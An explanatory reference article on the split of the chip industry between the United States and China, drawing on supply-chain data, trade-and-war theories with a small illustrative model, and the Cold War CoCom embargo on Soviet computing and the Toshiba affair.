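# The split of the chip industry between the United States and China, and its effect on strategic stability

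## How chips are made, and why shared supply chains might keep the peace

Semiconductor chips are small pieces of silicon, patterned with circuits, that compute and store data in almost every electronic device. For decades, firms in the United States, Europe and East Asia, including China, have made chips through one worldwide supply chain, in which each firm specialises in a step and buys the rest from others. That chain is now dividing. The United States began to restrict sales of chip technology to China during Donald Trump's first presidency and later widened the restrictions. China has made self-sufficiency in advanced chips a central aim of its current five-year plan. If both countries continue, the world will have one chip industry tied to the United States and its allies and another under Chinese control.

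The split matters for security as well as commerce. Advanced chips train and run artificial intelligence (AI), which has uses in weapons and military command, and Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, makes most of the best ones. One worry is that two countries that no longer need each other's goods have less to lose by fighting. Another is that a government that doesn't trade with its rival will know less about the rival's AI and will arm itself based on guesses. Others think the split is harmless, or even calming, because it removes a means of pressure that each side uses against the other. Judging between these views requires knowing who makes what, and why people came to think that trade prevents wars.

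### From design software to finished chip

Chips fall into two broad groups. Logic chips calculate by switching tiny currents on and off (Oxman, 2026), and memory chips store data. An AI chip such as the H200, from the American firm Nvidia, is a logic chip with stacks of memory beside it.

Chip design begins with software. A chip can have tens of billions of transistors (switches), far too many to draw by hand, so engineers describe what the circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) programs turn the description into a layout and check it for faults. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) lists the main suppliers as Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens of Germany. The United States holds 68% of the market for this software and for the ready-made circuit blocks that designers license, and China holds 3%, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply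 chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025), a trade-press digest of industry and think-tank data.

The United States accounts for 51% of chip design worldwide and China for 6%. Nvidia leads in AI chips, and AMD and Broadcom are other large American designers. None of the three manufactures its own AI processors. They send out design files, which a specialist uses to make masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

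The factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon. Shin-Etsu of Japan is the largest wafer maker. The factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto it. Other machines then etch material away or deposit it wherever the pattern leaves the surface exposed. The factory repeats these steps for dozens of layers.

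Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns. Lasers from the German firm TRUMPF vaporise droplets of tin to produce the light, and mirrors from Zeiss, also German, steer it to the wafer. The industry labels its generations of chips in nanometres (nm), though for the smallest the number is now more a brand name than a measurement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed the world's chip factories in *The chip landscape*. It reports that factories need EUV machines to make chips from the 5nm generation onwards, which include the leading AI processors.

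Raw materials come from another set of countries. Pham and Scholten name China and Ukraine, and China has already put export controls on its rare earth minerals. Specialty chemicals, including photoresist, come from Japan. Market share is a poor guide to a country's importance here. Evertiq puts Japan's share of chip materials at only 12%, against Taiwan's 28%, yet a factory stops if it loses its Japanese photoresist.

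A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan, by far the largest, had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung of South Korea at 6% and SMIC, China's largest, at 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gave TSMC 72.5% for the previous quarter. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts Taiwan's total share above 78%; Tung is a Taiwanese government representative, but the figure is consistent with the others. TSMC's share is smaller under a wider definition of the market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, uses this definition and expects TSMC to reach 44% in 2026.

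Taiwan's lead looks even smaller when measured by factory capacity. The OECD puts Taiwan's capacity for advanced logic at 1.55 million wafers a month, in 8-inch equivalents, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. But the OECD counts anything below 20nm as advanced, including plants about ten years behind the frontier, so the foundry shares are probably a better guide to Taiwan's lead in AI chips.

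An AI chip's processor would sit idle much of the time if it had to wait for ordinary memory, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed right next to the processor. Two South Korean firms dominate the HBM market. SK hynix took 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 33%, while Micron, an American firm, took 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). No Chinese firm appears in that list. In DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, China's CXMT had 10%, up from 4% a year earlier.

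The last step is packaging, which joins processor and memory on a common base and seals them into one unit. TSMC leads in the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Its method is called CoWoS, and Zeng reports that the company has raised its monthly target to 125,000 wafers. China has the largest share of ordinary packaging, assembly and testing, at 30%, just ahead of Taiwan.

Nobody makes an AI chip alone. *Silicon Triangle* (Diamond, Ellis and Schell, 2023) cites an industry executive who said that the inputs to a typical finished chip may cross national borders hundreds of times. The United States relies on other countries too. Companies based there took 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, the highest share since 1984, according to the American industry's trade association (LaRocca, 2026, *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*). Yet only about a tenth of the world's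 wafer fabrication happens in the United States.

Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that they are controlled by one or a few suppliers that no one can quickly replace. *The Semiconductor Value Chain* (Kleinhans and Baisakova, 2020) found chokepoints at many levels and concluded that any country would struggle to claim self-reliance. Existing factories can do little to make up for lost production elsewhere. Of the 48 plants in the OECD's database that can make advanced logic chips, 96% make nothing else, and a plant built for power chips cannot switch to AI processors when another foundry shuts down.

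The dependence is mutual but uneven. China has the world's largest capacity for making older logic chips, 4.23 million wafers a month by the OECD's count, and these chips go into cars and appliances everywhere. But it lacks the design tools, the EUV machines and the best foundries.

### Decoupling and strategic stability

Decoupling is the deliberate reduction of one economy's reliance on another, here in chips and in the tools and materials used to make them. The term's meaning is disputed. *Taiwan* (Lin, 2023), a study of the island's position between the United States and China, uses it for a steady reduction of economic and technological interdependence with China. The study distinguishes this from "de-risking", a term more popular in Europe that mostly means diversification.

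Diversification means having more than one supplier, so that a single earthquake or blockade cannot halt production. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) forecast that by 2032 there would be leading-edge factories in the United States, Europe and Japan as well as in Taiwan and South Korea, and that American capacity would be 203% higher than in 2022. A new TSMC plant in Arizona adds a second site to the supply chain without cutting anyone out, because it still needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

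Decoupling deliberately reduces what each rival would lose if exchange between them stopped, whereas diversification among friendly countries may not. The Arizona plant blurs this distinction. It does not change America's reliance on China, but it does reduce what the United States would lose in a war over Taiwan, which could by itself change how the parties to such a war behave.

Strategic stability is a term from nuclear strategy for a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for arms. Crisis stability exists when neither side thinks, in a crisis, that attacking is better than waiting. Bombers parked in the open undermine it, because both sides know that whoever fires first can destroy the other's force on the ground. Missiles on hidden submarines restore it, because they would survive a first strike. Arms-race stability exists when neither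 side believes that building more weapons would give it a decisive lead, or that holding back would leave it fatally behind. The same change can improve one kind of stability and weaken the other. For example, two navies that rush to build hidden submarines are in an arms race, but the submarines make a surprise attack less tempting.

Chips affect both crisis stability and arms race stability. In a crisis, leaders consider what they would lose by cutting off trade. And because the pace of AI development depends heavily on computing power, the two countries also have reason to race over chip factories, especially if neither government can tell how far the other has got.

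### Theories of trade and war

The oldest argument is that two countries that trade would lose that trade in a war, as well as lives and money, so leaders who weigh these losses should fight less often. Economists call the lost trade an opportunity cost. Gartzke, a political scientist, points out two limits to this reasoning. Losses that leaders fail to foresee cannot restrain them. And states in these theories still want to fight; trade restrains them without settling their dispute.

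The amount of trade is also a bad measure of the harm a cutoff would do, which depends on how badly a country would miss what it lost and for how long. Russia sold Europe large quantities of energy but still invaded Ukraine, and Pham and Scholten note that it then redirected those exports with manageable disruption. In their comparison, a country that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel is far more exposed than one that exports $1 billion of lithography optics, because buyers can get steel elsewhere.

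Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, asks instead what a conqueror would gain. As Pham and Scholten summarise him, the spread of production across many countries should discourage the conquest of territory. Imperial Japan could seize the oil fields of what is now Indonesia and pump the oil, but an army that seizes a chip foundry still needs Dutch engineers, American software and Japanese chemicals to run it. Pham and Scholten add that a foundry's value would be a strong reason to invade if it could run on local inputs alone. The argument covers only economic motives, and a government that wants a territory for reasons of national identity may accept that the conquest will lose money.

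Realists, who explain international relations mainly through power and insecurity, argue that interdependence makes war more likely. A state that relies on foreigners for something vital is vulnerable to them, and it may go to war to seize the resources and markets that would free it from that dependence. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* compares this theory with the liberal one and finds considerable evidence for both, even though they make opposite predictions.

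Copeland (2014) argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* that the effect of trade dependence on peace depends on trade expectations, meaning a government's estimate of how likely it is to keep access to the goods it needs. While leaders expect trade to last, dependence discourages war because fighting would sacrifice the future benefits of that trade. Once they expect to be cut off, the same dependence gives them a reason to fight soon, before the shortage weakens them. Japan in 1941, short of oil and under an American embargo, is the familiar example. Suppliers find it hard to reassure buyers because they cannot bind themselves to keep selling. Expectations are also hard to measure, and Copeland relies on historical study of some forty conflicts among major powers, where the conclusions depend heavily on how one interprets what leaders believed at the time.

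Gartzke doubts that Copeland's argument adds much that is new. Every opportunity cost lies in the future, so a state that trades today and expects to continue is in the same position as one that does not trade yet but expects to start. That logic seems right, but Copeland's practical point still holds, because anyone who infers a country's stake in peace from last year's trade figures will misjudge it whenever expectations have changed.

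*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) offers a reason why a supplier might cut off a good customer. A stronger state may fear that a weaker one's economic growth will one day threaten its security, and so try to hold that growth back. The weaker state may then prefer war even if it is rising, though a rising power usually has reason to wait. The paper's main case is the Second World War, but its description also closely fits a strong country that restricts a growing one's access to chips.

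Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, explain that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state can use a hub against others if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. The state can watch what flows through the hub (the panopticon effect) or shut an adversary out (the chokepoint effect). Their cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that an actor draws from its place in the network.

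Chips fit this account, except that the United States does not have authority over every hub. ASML is subject to Dutch law, and the United States had to press the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own. The panopticon effect deserves as much attention as the chokepoint. Whoever supplies a rival's chips learns something about how many the rival has, and loses that knowledge when the trade ends.

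### A small model

These theories disagree less than they seem to, and a few symbols make it easier to see where they differ. The model below, which is this reference's own illustration, considers one state that depends on imported chips and is deciding whether to go to war.

Let S be what the state loses if it is cut off. Let p be the chance that the state keeps its access if it stays at peace, and q the chance that conquest would secure access. Let N be the net gain from war apart from trade, meaning what the state hopes to win minus its military and political losses. All four are the leaders' own estimates, and S and N are in the same arbitrary units.

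In peace the state gets cut off with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × S. In war it gains N and goes without chips with probability 1 − q, so it expects N − (1 − q) × S. War pays if

N − (1 − q) × S > −(1 − p) × S.

Adding (1 − q) × S to both sides leaves (1 − q) × S − (1 − p) × S on the right. The two terms in S alone cancel, and the condition becomes

N > (p − q) × S.

The right-hand side represents how strongly trade deters war. The traditional argument about the cost of war concerns S, while Brooks gives a reason to think q is small. Copeland focuses on p, and Farrell and Newman describe how another government comes to control it. Realists are thinking of a world where p is low and q is high.

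Suppose N is 30, so that without trade the state would fight.

| The state's position | S | p | q | (p − q) × S | Result with N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent, and confident of its suppliers | 100 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 85 | Deterred |
| Dependent, and expecting a cut-off | 100 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 25 | War pays |
| Largely self-sufficient | 30 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 25.5 | War pays |
| Dependent, expecting a cut-off, able to seize supplies | 100 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −60 | War pays |

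Trade deters comfortably in the first case. Export controls move the state to the second case if they convince it that it will lose access even if it stays at peace, and a domestic chip industry moves it to the third. Both changes lower the hurdle to almost the same height, but the first is easier to reverse. In the second case, deterrence returns as soon as the state puts p above 0.35. In the third, even certain access (p = 1) gives a hurdle of only 28.5, so no change in trade policy can restore deterrence. In practice the two changes tend to come together, since a country that expects to be cut off has a strong reason to build its own factories. Pham and Scholten argue that American restrictions have pushed China to replace foreign components regardless of what it does about Taiwan, so it has less to lose by escalating.

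The fourth case is the realists'. The hurdle is negative, which means that dependence pushes the state towards war. A state with N = 30 would fight at any level of S, so this example uses N = −20, which means that war is a mistake on its other merits. At S = 100 the state fights, because −20 is greater than the hurdle of −60. If S falls to 30, the hurdle rises to −18 and the state does not fight, because −20 is less than −18. Whether decoupling makes war more or less likely therefore depends on the sign of p − q. For chips, most of the argument is about p, because few people think that an invader could get the whole chain running again.

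The model leaves out a great deal. It includes only one state's stakes, but the other side has stakes too, and a defender that needs a disputed territory less may defend it less, which raises the attacker's N. It compares war with peace, but the frightening comparison in a crisis is between striking first and being struck. It allows only peace or all-out war, with no options in between, such as a blockade. It also omits bargaining, in which a rival may press harder for concessions from a country that visibly has a lot to lose. Because it omits arms races as well, it covers at most half of strategic stability. The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones with much confidence.

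The model also implies that a state will stay at peace even without trade if N is strongly negative, as it is when war would bring defeat or nuclear retaliation. With N at −500 and S at zero, the condition for war is far from met. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, and Western governments embargoed advanced computers for most of the Cold War, yet the two countries never fought each other directly.

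## The Western embargo on Soviet computing, 1949 to 1994

For most of the Cold War the world had two computer industries. The United States and its allies refused to sell their best machines to the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet Union built its own, largely by copying Western ones. It is hard to say whether this separation contributed to the peace between the two sides, partly because the separation was never complete.

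### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which they founded in 1949 to keep military technology from communist countries, at first including China. The members were the United States, most of NATO and Japan, and their number reached seventeen after Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s. They had an informal agreement rather than a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, explain that this suited governments that preferred not to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met in secret, and Bown (2023) notes that their decisions had to be unanimous. A 1951 American law added some pressure by threatening to cut aid to countries that sold embargoed goods.

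CoCom kept three lists, covering nuclear equipment, weapons, and industrial goods with military uses. Computers and chips were on the third. A government whose company wanted to sell a listed item could ask the committee for an exception by arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. The United States asked for many of them, which encouraged other governments to ask too.

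Enforcement was weak. Each government policed its own firms, and CoCom, with a staff of about fourteen in the 1980s, could not fine anyone. American licensing was also fairly permissive. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) cites Senate testimony that the Commerce Department refused fewer than 5% of applications to export to the Soviet Union in 1978, though firms presumably did not apply when they expected a refusal.

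The embargo lists also grew. The Bucy Report, written by a Pentagon task force in 1976, argued that manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished products, and know-how is much harder to separate into civilian and military kinds. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to restrict even ordinary personal computers. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how the allies managed to cooperate as well as they did. He and Lind later judged that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the embargo was narrow, and less well in the 1970s and 1980s.

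CoCom closed in March 1994 because the bloc it was set up to contain no longer existed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia. Members exchange information about sensitive exports, but each decides for itself which to allow.

### Copying, buying and stealing

The Soviet Union tried to build its own chip industry. In 1962 its leaders made Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, the centre of Soviet microelectronics, with research institutes and factories side by side. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had spied for Moscow and fled there, helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to back the idea. Engineers at Zelenograd and elsewhere could design chips, but their ministry mostly told them to copy American ones because it knew they would work.

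At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies decided to model their large computers on IBM's System/360, a family of machines that could all run the same programs. They did so mainly for the software, since a working copy could run programs that American companies had already written and tested. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the best Soviet computers, opposed the decision. Engineers took apart a 360 that agents had smuggled in through Poland. The resulting series, called Ryad, reached users seven to eight years after the IBM originals, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a now declassified assessment. The second generation, copied from IBM's next family, was just as late.

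Some Soviet products were incompatible with Western equipment, so they would not have suited the world market even if there had been demand for them. Western manufacturers spaced a chip's pins a tenth of an inch (2.54 millimetres) apart, while Soviet factories rounded this to 2.5 millimetres. The difference hardly matters on a small chip, but on one with twenty pins along each side it adds up to about three quarters of a millimetre, so the chip does not sit properly in a Western socket. Software had similar problems. Two Soviet minicomputers used the architecture of a Hewlett-Packard machine but could not run its programs.

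A closed market kept Soviet production small. Firms in the non-communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times lower. Engineers learn which production steps ruin chips by studying the failures, and this takes much longer at a plant that makes thousands of chips than at one that makes millions.

The Soviet Union made up part of the difference by espionage. In 1963 the KGB set up a department for this purpose, Directorate T. According to Lind and Mastanduno, about a thousand of its agents were hunting for foreign technology in the early 1980s, including some sixty at the consulate near Silicon Valley. A CIA report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) describes how dummy companies in the West bought chipmaking equipment and shipped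 it from country to country to hide its destination. The CIA estimated that this equipment, together with legal purchases, could have met all of the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics, or half of the whole country's, if the Soviets had combined it properly.

That condition was often hard to meet. A Japanese firm built a complete factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire computer memory, and handed it over in December 1976, the same year the firm stopped making such memory itself. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first eighteen months, less than a twentieth of its capacity for that period. The CIA's sources blamed poor Soviet metal rather than the Japanese equipment.

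The Soviet Union had a separate chip industry and had lost the benefits of trade, but it still relied on its Western rivals for designs. The CIA report of 1982 concluded that the Soviet Union could not have reached its level in microelectronics without Western technology.

### How many years behind

American officials produced many estimates of the Soviet lag. Lind and Mastanduno cite a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, covers a 1983 intelligence estimate on Soviet military technology. The Department of Defense published another estimate in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which drew on papers from a KGB officer code-named Farewell.

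| Source and date | What it covers | Western lead in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 |
| CIA, 1983 | Technology available for future weapons | about 5 |
| CIA, March 1985 | Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| CIA, March 1985 | Memory chips | 3–5 |
| CIA, March 1985 | Mainframe computers | 7–8 |
| CIA, March 1985 | High-performance disks | about 10 |
| Department of Defense, September 1985 | Microelectronics in the mid-1970s | 10–12 |
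| Department of Defense, September 1985 | Microelectronics in the mid-1980s | 4–6 |

These estimates are hard to reconcile. Mountain's estimate of a two-to-five-year lead and the Pentagon's later figure of ten to twelve years describe almost the same period. It was also unclear whether the gap was narrowing or widening. The 1983 estimate found that the Soviets had narrowed it in nearly all key technologies, but the CIA's computer specialists expected them to fall further behind throughout the 1980s.

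Estimates of the American lead depend partly on definition. The specialists compared the dates on which each side first delivered a similar civilian product, and warned that accounting for quantity and quality would add several years to the lead, about four for mainframes. The Pentagon also wanted tighter controls, and evidence that the Soviets had gained a lot from theft supported its case. The lead was probably about four to eight years for most chips and computers in the mid-1980s.

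Researchers disagree about how much of the lag CoCom caused. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet technology imports, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Levin and colleagues are more sceptical and blame the Soviet system, because the gap did not close after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969. That test is imperfect, since the relaxation never covered the newest machines, but plenty of other evidence supports their explanation. Factory managers had quotas to meet and gained nothing by trying something new, and secrecy kept engineers from learning what others were doing. The CIA thought officials also feared what citizens might do with computers. British exporters of chemical equipment had to rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three turns anticlockwise. AFSA's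 *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports that 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand years after Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers.

The same article takes Moscow's persistent lobbying against the controls as a sign that they hurt, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked for practical purposes. The two explanations are compatible. The embargo made an existing weakness worse, because a factory with a stolen machine gets no training or spare parts from the maker.

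### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet submarines

The most notorious leak involved machine tools. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold the Soviet Union eight large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Four of the machines could control nine axes at once, which helps in carving a propeller blade's complex curves. A well-shaped blade makes less noise, so a submarine that uses it is harder for navies to find, since they search mainly by listening.

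The Japanese trading company that handled the sale described the machines as simpler lathes on the export application, and the ministry in Tokyo believed the description. The Americans found out years later from one of the trading company's employees. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers, and the chairman and the president of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, then roughly $16,000, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences.

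The Toshiba affair reflects poorly on CoCom's ability to stop restricted exports. One false form was enough to evade the control, and only an informer exposed the sale. The affair also showed how one violation can lead to another. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The French government later defended those sales partly on the grounds that CoCom did not work very well.

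A separate dispute is whether the machines made Soviet submarines quieter. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* states as fact that they did, and Lind and Mastanduno write that NATO could no longer track the submarines. Duncan Hunter, the congressman who led the criticism of Toshiba, made the more limited claim that the range at which American submarines could detect Soviet ones had fallen by half. He thought making up for this would take thirty new submarines and $30 billion.

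The timing is evidence against giving Toshiba most of the credit, because quieter Soviet submarines were already entering service in the late 1970s, before the first of its machines arrived. French machines with Kongsberg controls had gone to the same Leningrad shipyard in the mid-1970s, also for propeller work. From the late 1960s John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold the KGB secrets that showed how easily the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines, which gave Moscow a strong reason to quieten them. Soviet designers were also working on the machinery inside the hull, another source of noise. The Toshiba machines probably helped the yard make good blades faster and more consistently, but no public evidence separates their effect from that of the other changes.

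The effect on strategic stability is unclear even if the machines did matter. Quieter missile submarines are stabilising because they are harder to find, but quieter attack submarines are destabilising because they can approach the other side's missile submarines undetected. American officials worried mostly about attack submarines, but the same shipyard equipment can be used to build both.

An earlier sale is easier to judge. In the 1970s the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which go into the gyroscopes that guide missiles. More accurate missiles can destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos, so each side has more reason to fire first in a crisis. Blocking the sale would have helped stability, though perhaps not by much. Several other countries sold similar grinding machines, and the CIA thought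 the Soviets could have made enough bearings with their own equipment by throwing away the many defective ones.

### Why the blocs did not fight

Trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, never exceeded 10% of the CoCom countries' total trade. Most historians credit the peace mainly to nuclear weapons, because from the 1960s each side could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

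The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in his 1986 essay *The Long Peace*, added other causes of the peace. Power was divided between two states rather than several, which made miscalculation less likely, and satellites made it hard to prepare a surprise attack unseen. Gaddis also thought the two economies were largely independent, which gave the superpowers fewer occasions to quarrel. This economic argument is the best historical support for the view that decoupling is harmless or even calming. The political scientist John Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons were needed and argues that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to deter another, but there is no way to test which explanation is right.

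Copeland, whose theory centers on leaders' expectations of future trade, gives trade a larger role. He argues that the hope of Western goods and technology made Soviet leaders more accommodating in the early 1970s and again after 1985. If he is right, the embargo was useful partly because the West could offer to relax it. But these leaders also had several other reasons to want better relations, including the cost of the arms race, so it is difficult to tell how much the hope of trade added.

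Arms control also helped, and it depended on satellites. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit their missile defences and freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide the relevant weapons from them. The negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles largely because satellites could detect silos but not missiles stored in warehouses. In 1987 the two sides agreed to scrap their land-based medium-range missiles and let inspectors visit each other's bases. These agreements required almost no trade, but each side had to be able to check the other's weapons.

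### What the West could and could not see

The missile gap is the standard example of what happens without such knowledge. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence had few means of checking. In 1958 it forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for the presidency on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

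U-2 spy planes found few missiles but covered only part of the country, and their flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August an American satellite returned its first film, which showed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 the estimate had dropped to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably lower still. Kennedy had already sped up the American missile programmes, and the United States later deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. President Lyndon Johnson later admitted that the country had built weapons it didn't need because of fears that satellite photographs would have dispelled.

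But better information did not calm everyone. In October 1961 the US government announced how far ahead it was. Many historians think this was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year, which brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than they had ever been. Secrecy had protected a weak Soviet force, and without it he needed another way to make up for the weakness.

Satellites were of little use for judging Soviet computing, so the CIA's specialists relied on catalogues, export brochures, trade fair exhibits, conversations with émigrés and the occasional chip that came into American hands. They could identify 20 types of Soviet microprocessor and match most of them to the American products they resembled, but they had only fragmentary information on production volumes. In March 1985 they knew of no Soviet weapon that contained a microprocessor, although they were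 confident that such weapons existed or soon would.

The specialists remarked that the Soviet minicomputers provided a good basis for comparison because they were copies of American ones. An analyst who knows when the original went on sale needs only the date of the copy to measure the gap. Analysts cannot use this method when a rival designs its own chips.

The embargo also produced intelligence, because the Soviets had to reveal what they lacked to get it. The Farewell papers contained lists of the technology they wanted. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, the papers recorded that Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 requests for hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980, and that about 70% of the items were under Western export controls. The share was similar over the next five years, although Western controls had become stricter. The United States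 also used the lists to slip faulty designs and sabotaged equipment into the Soviet supply. A government that discovers such tampering has one more reason to distrust anything it buys from its rival.

### Did falling behind make Soviet leaders cautious or alarmed?

Soviet commanders knew they were behind and thought it mattered. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until 1984, told an American journalist that his country could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* describes the Pentagon's plan to use the American advantage in microelectronics and data processing to build accurate cruise missiles and self-guided bombs that could strike far behind Soviet lines.

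There is good evidence of Soviet alarm in the early 1980s. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. For this it built a computer model that scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. An American intelligence review later reported that Soviet analysts considered 60% the minimum for safety, and that the score had fallen to 45% by 1984. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defence that would rely heavily on fast computers, the area in which the CIA thought the Soviet lag was most damaging. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, accused him of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. That November some Soviet air units went on alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, though historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

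Most of the evidence for caution comes from later in the decade. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, made microelectronics and computers central to his economic plans, according to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987). The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* describes a Soviet goal of matching the West in technology, economic strength and military power by 2000. A government that needed fifteen years of calm to catch up had good reason to avoid a confrontation. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that isolation from the worldwide production of advanced goods raised the cost of the Soviet Union's rivalry with the West and so helped push it towards retreat.

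Over these years the technological gap shrank little, if at all, but the Soviet Union went from hunting for signs of attack to scrapping a whole class of missiles. The size of the gap therefore can't explain the response by itself. The difference was a new leader with different beliefs about American intentions. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders also faced new American missiles in Europe that could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes, so computing was at most part of the reason for their alarm. Two leaderships are a small sample, but they suggest that a power falling behind may become dangerous before it becomes accommodating.

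Poor computers might also have caused a war by accident. The CIA considered Soviet computers less reliable than American ones, but there is little evidence that the embargo caused false alarms. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds caused Soviet warning satellites to report American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false. That alarm did not come from a bad chip, but an earlier one in the United States did. In June 1980 the failure of a cheap chip made American warning screens show missiles that did not exist.

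### How China differs from the Soviet Union

The most important difference for strategic stability is that the United States and China have traded on an enormous scale and are now withdrawing from part of that trade, whereas the Soviet Union and the West never depended much on each other. The embargo therefore did not take away an existing reason for peace. The Cold War shows that rivals can stay at peace without trading, but it provides little evidence about the risks when a country expects to lose a supplier it already has.

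China also has a much larger economy relative to the United States than the Soviet Union ever had, and it sells to the whole world. It is the biggest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals that chipmakers need. Its factories can learn from supplying a mass market, which Soviet factories lacked. Levin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Chinese research still had some of the Soviet system's organisational faults, such as weak links between universities and companies. In 2025, Lind and Mastanduno were more impressed by Chinese firms' ability to absorb and improve on foreign technology, and pointed to China's 80% share of world solar cell exports. The growth of Huawei and its suppliers since then supports Lind and Mastanduno's view.

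In the early 1960s the US government bought almost every integrated circuit that American firms made, for missiles and the Moon programme. Commercial buyers now pay for the most advanced chips, and armed forces adapt the resulting technology. The Soviet military could take the best of a small national output and leave civilian users short. An embargo on China's military, by contrast, has to cover chips that millions of ordinary customers want, which means more smuggling routes and a higher cost to the sellers. The overlap between civilian and military use also makes military strength harder to judge from outside, since the same data centre can train a shopping assistant and run weapons simulations.

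Finally, the allies agree less than they used to. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and many had Soviet forces close to their borders. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China, and South Korea fears Chinese retaliation and being drawn into an American war. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, but the United States now negotiates with one government at a time. Chinese firms have used the months between American announcements and the allied measures that follow to stockpile chips, chemicals and lithography machines.

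## Huawei and the building of a separate Chinese chip industry

Unlike the Soviet Union, which never had much access to Western chips, Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, had plenty to lose. Before the American controls, it was one of TSMC's largest customers and the only one using TSMC's first EUV process, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a report from a laboratory that takes chips apart. Huawei now designs AI chips for SMIC to manufacture in China, and a domestic industry is growing up around the two companies. The more of the work that industry can do alone, the less China would lose if trade stopped.

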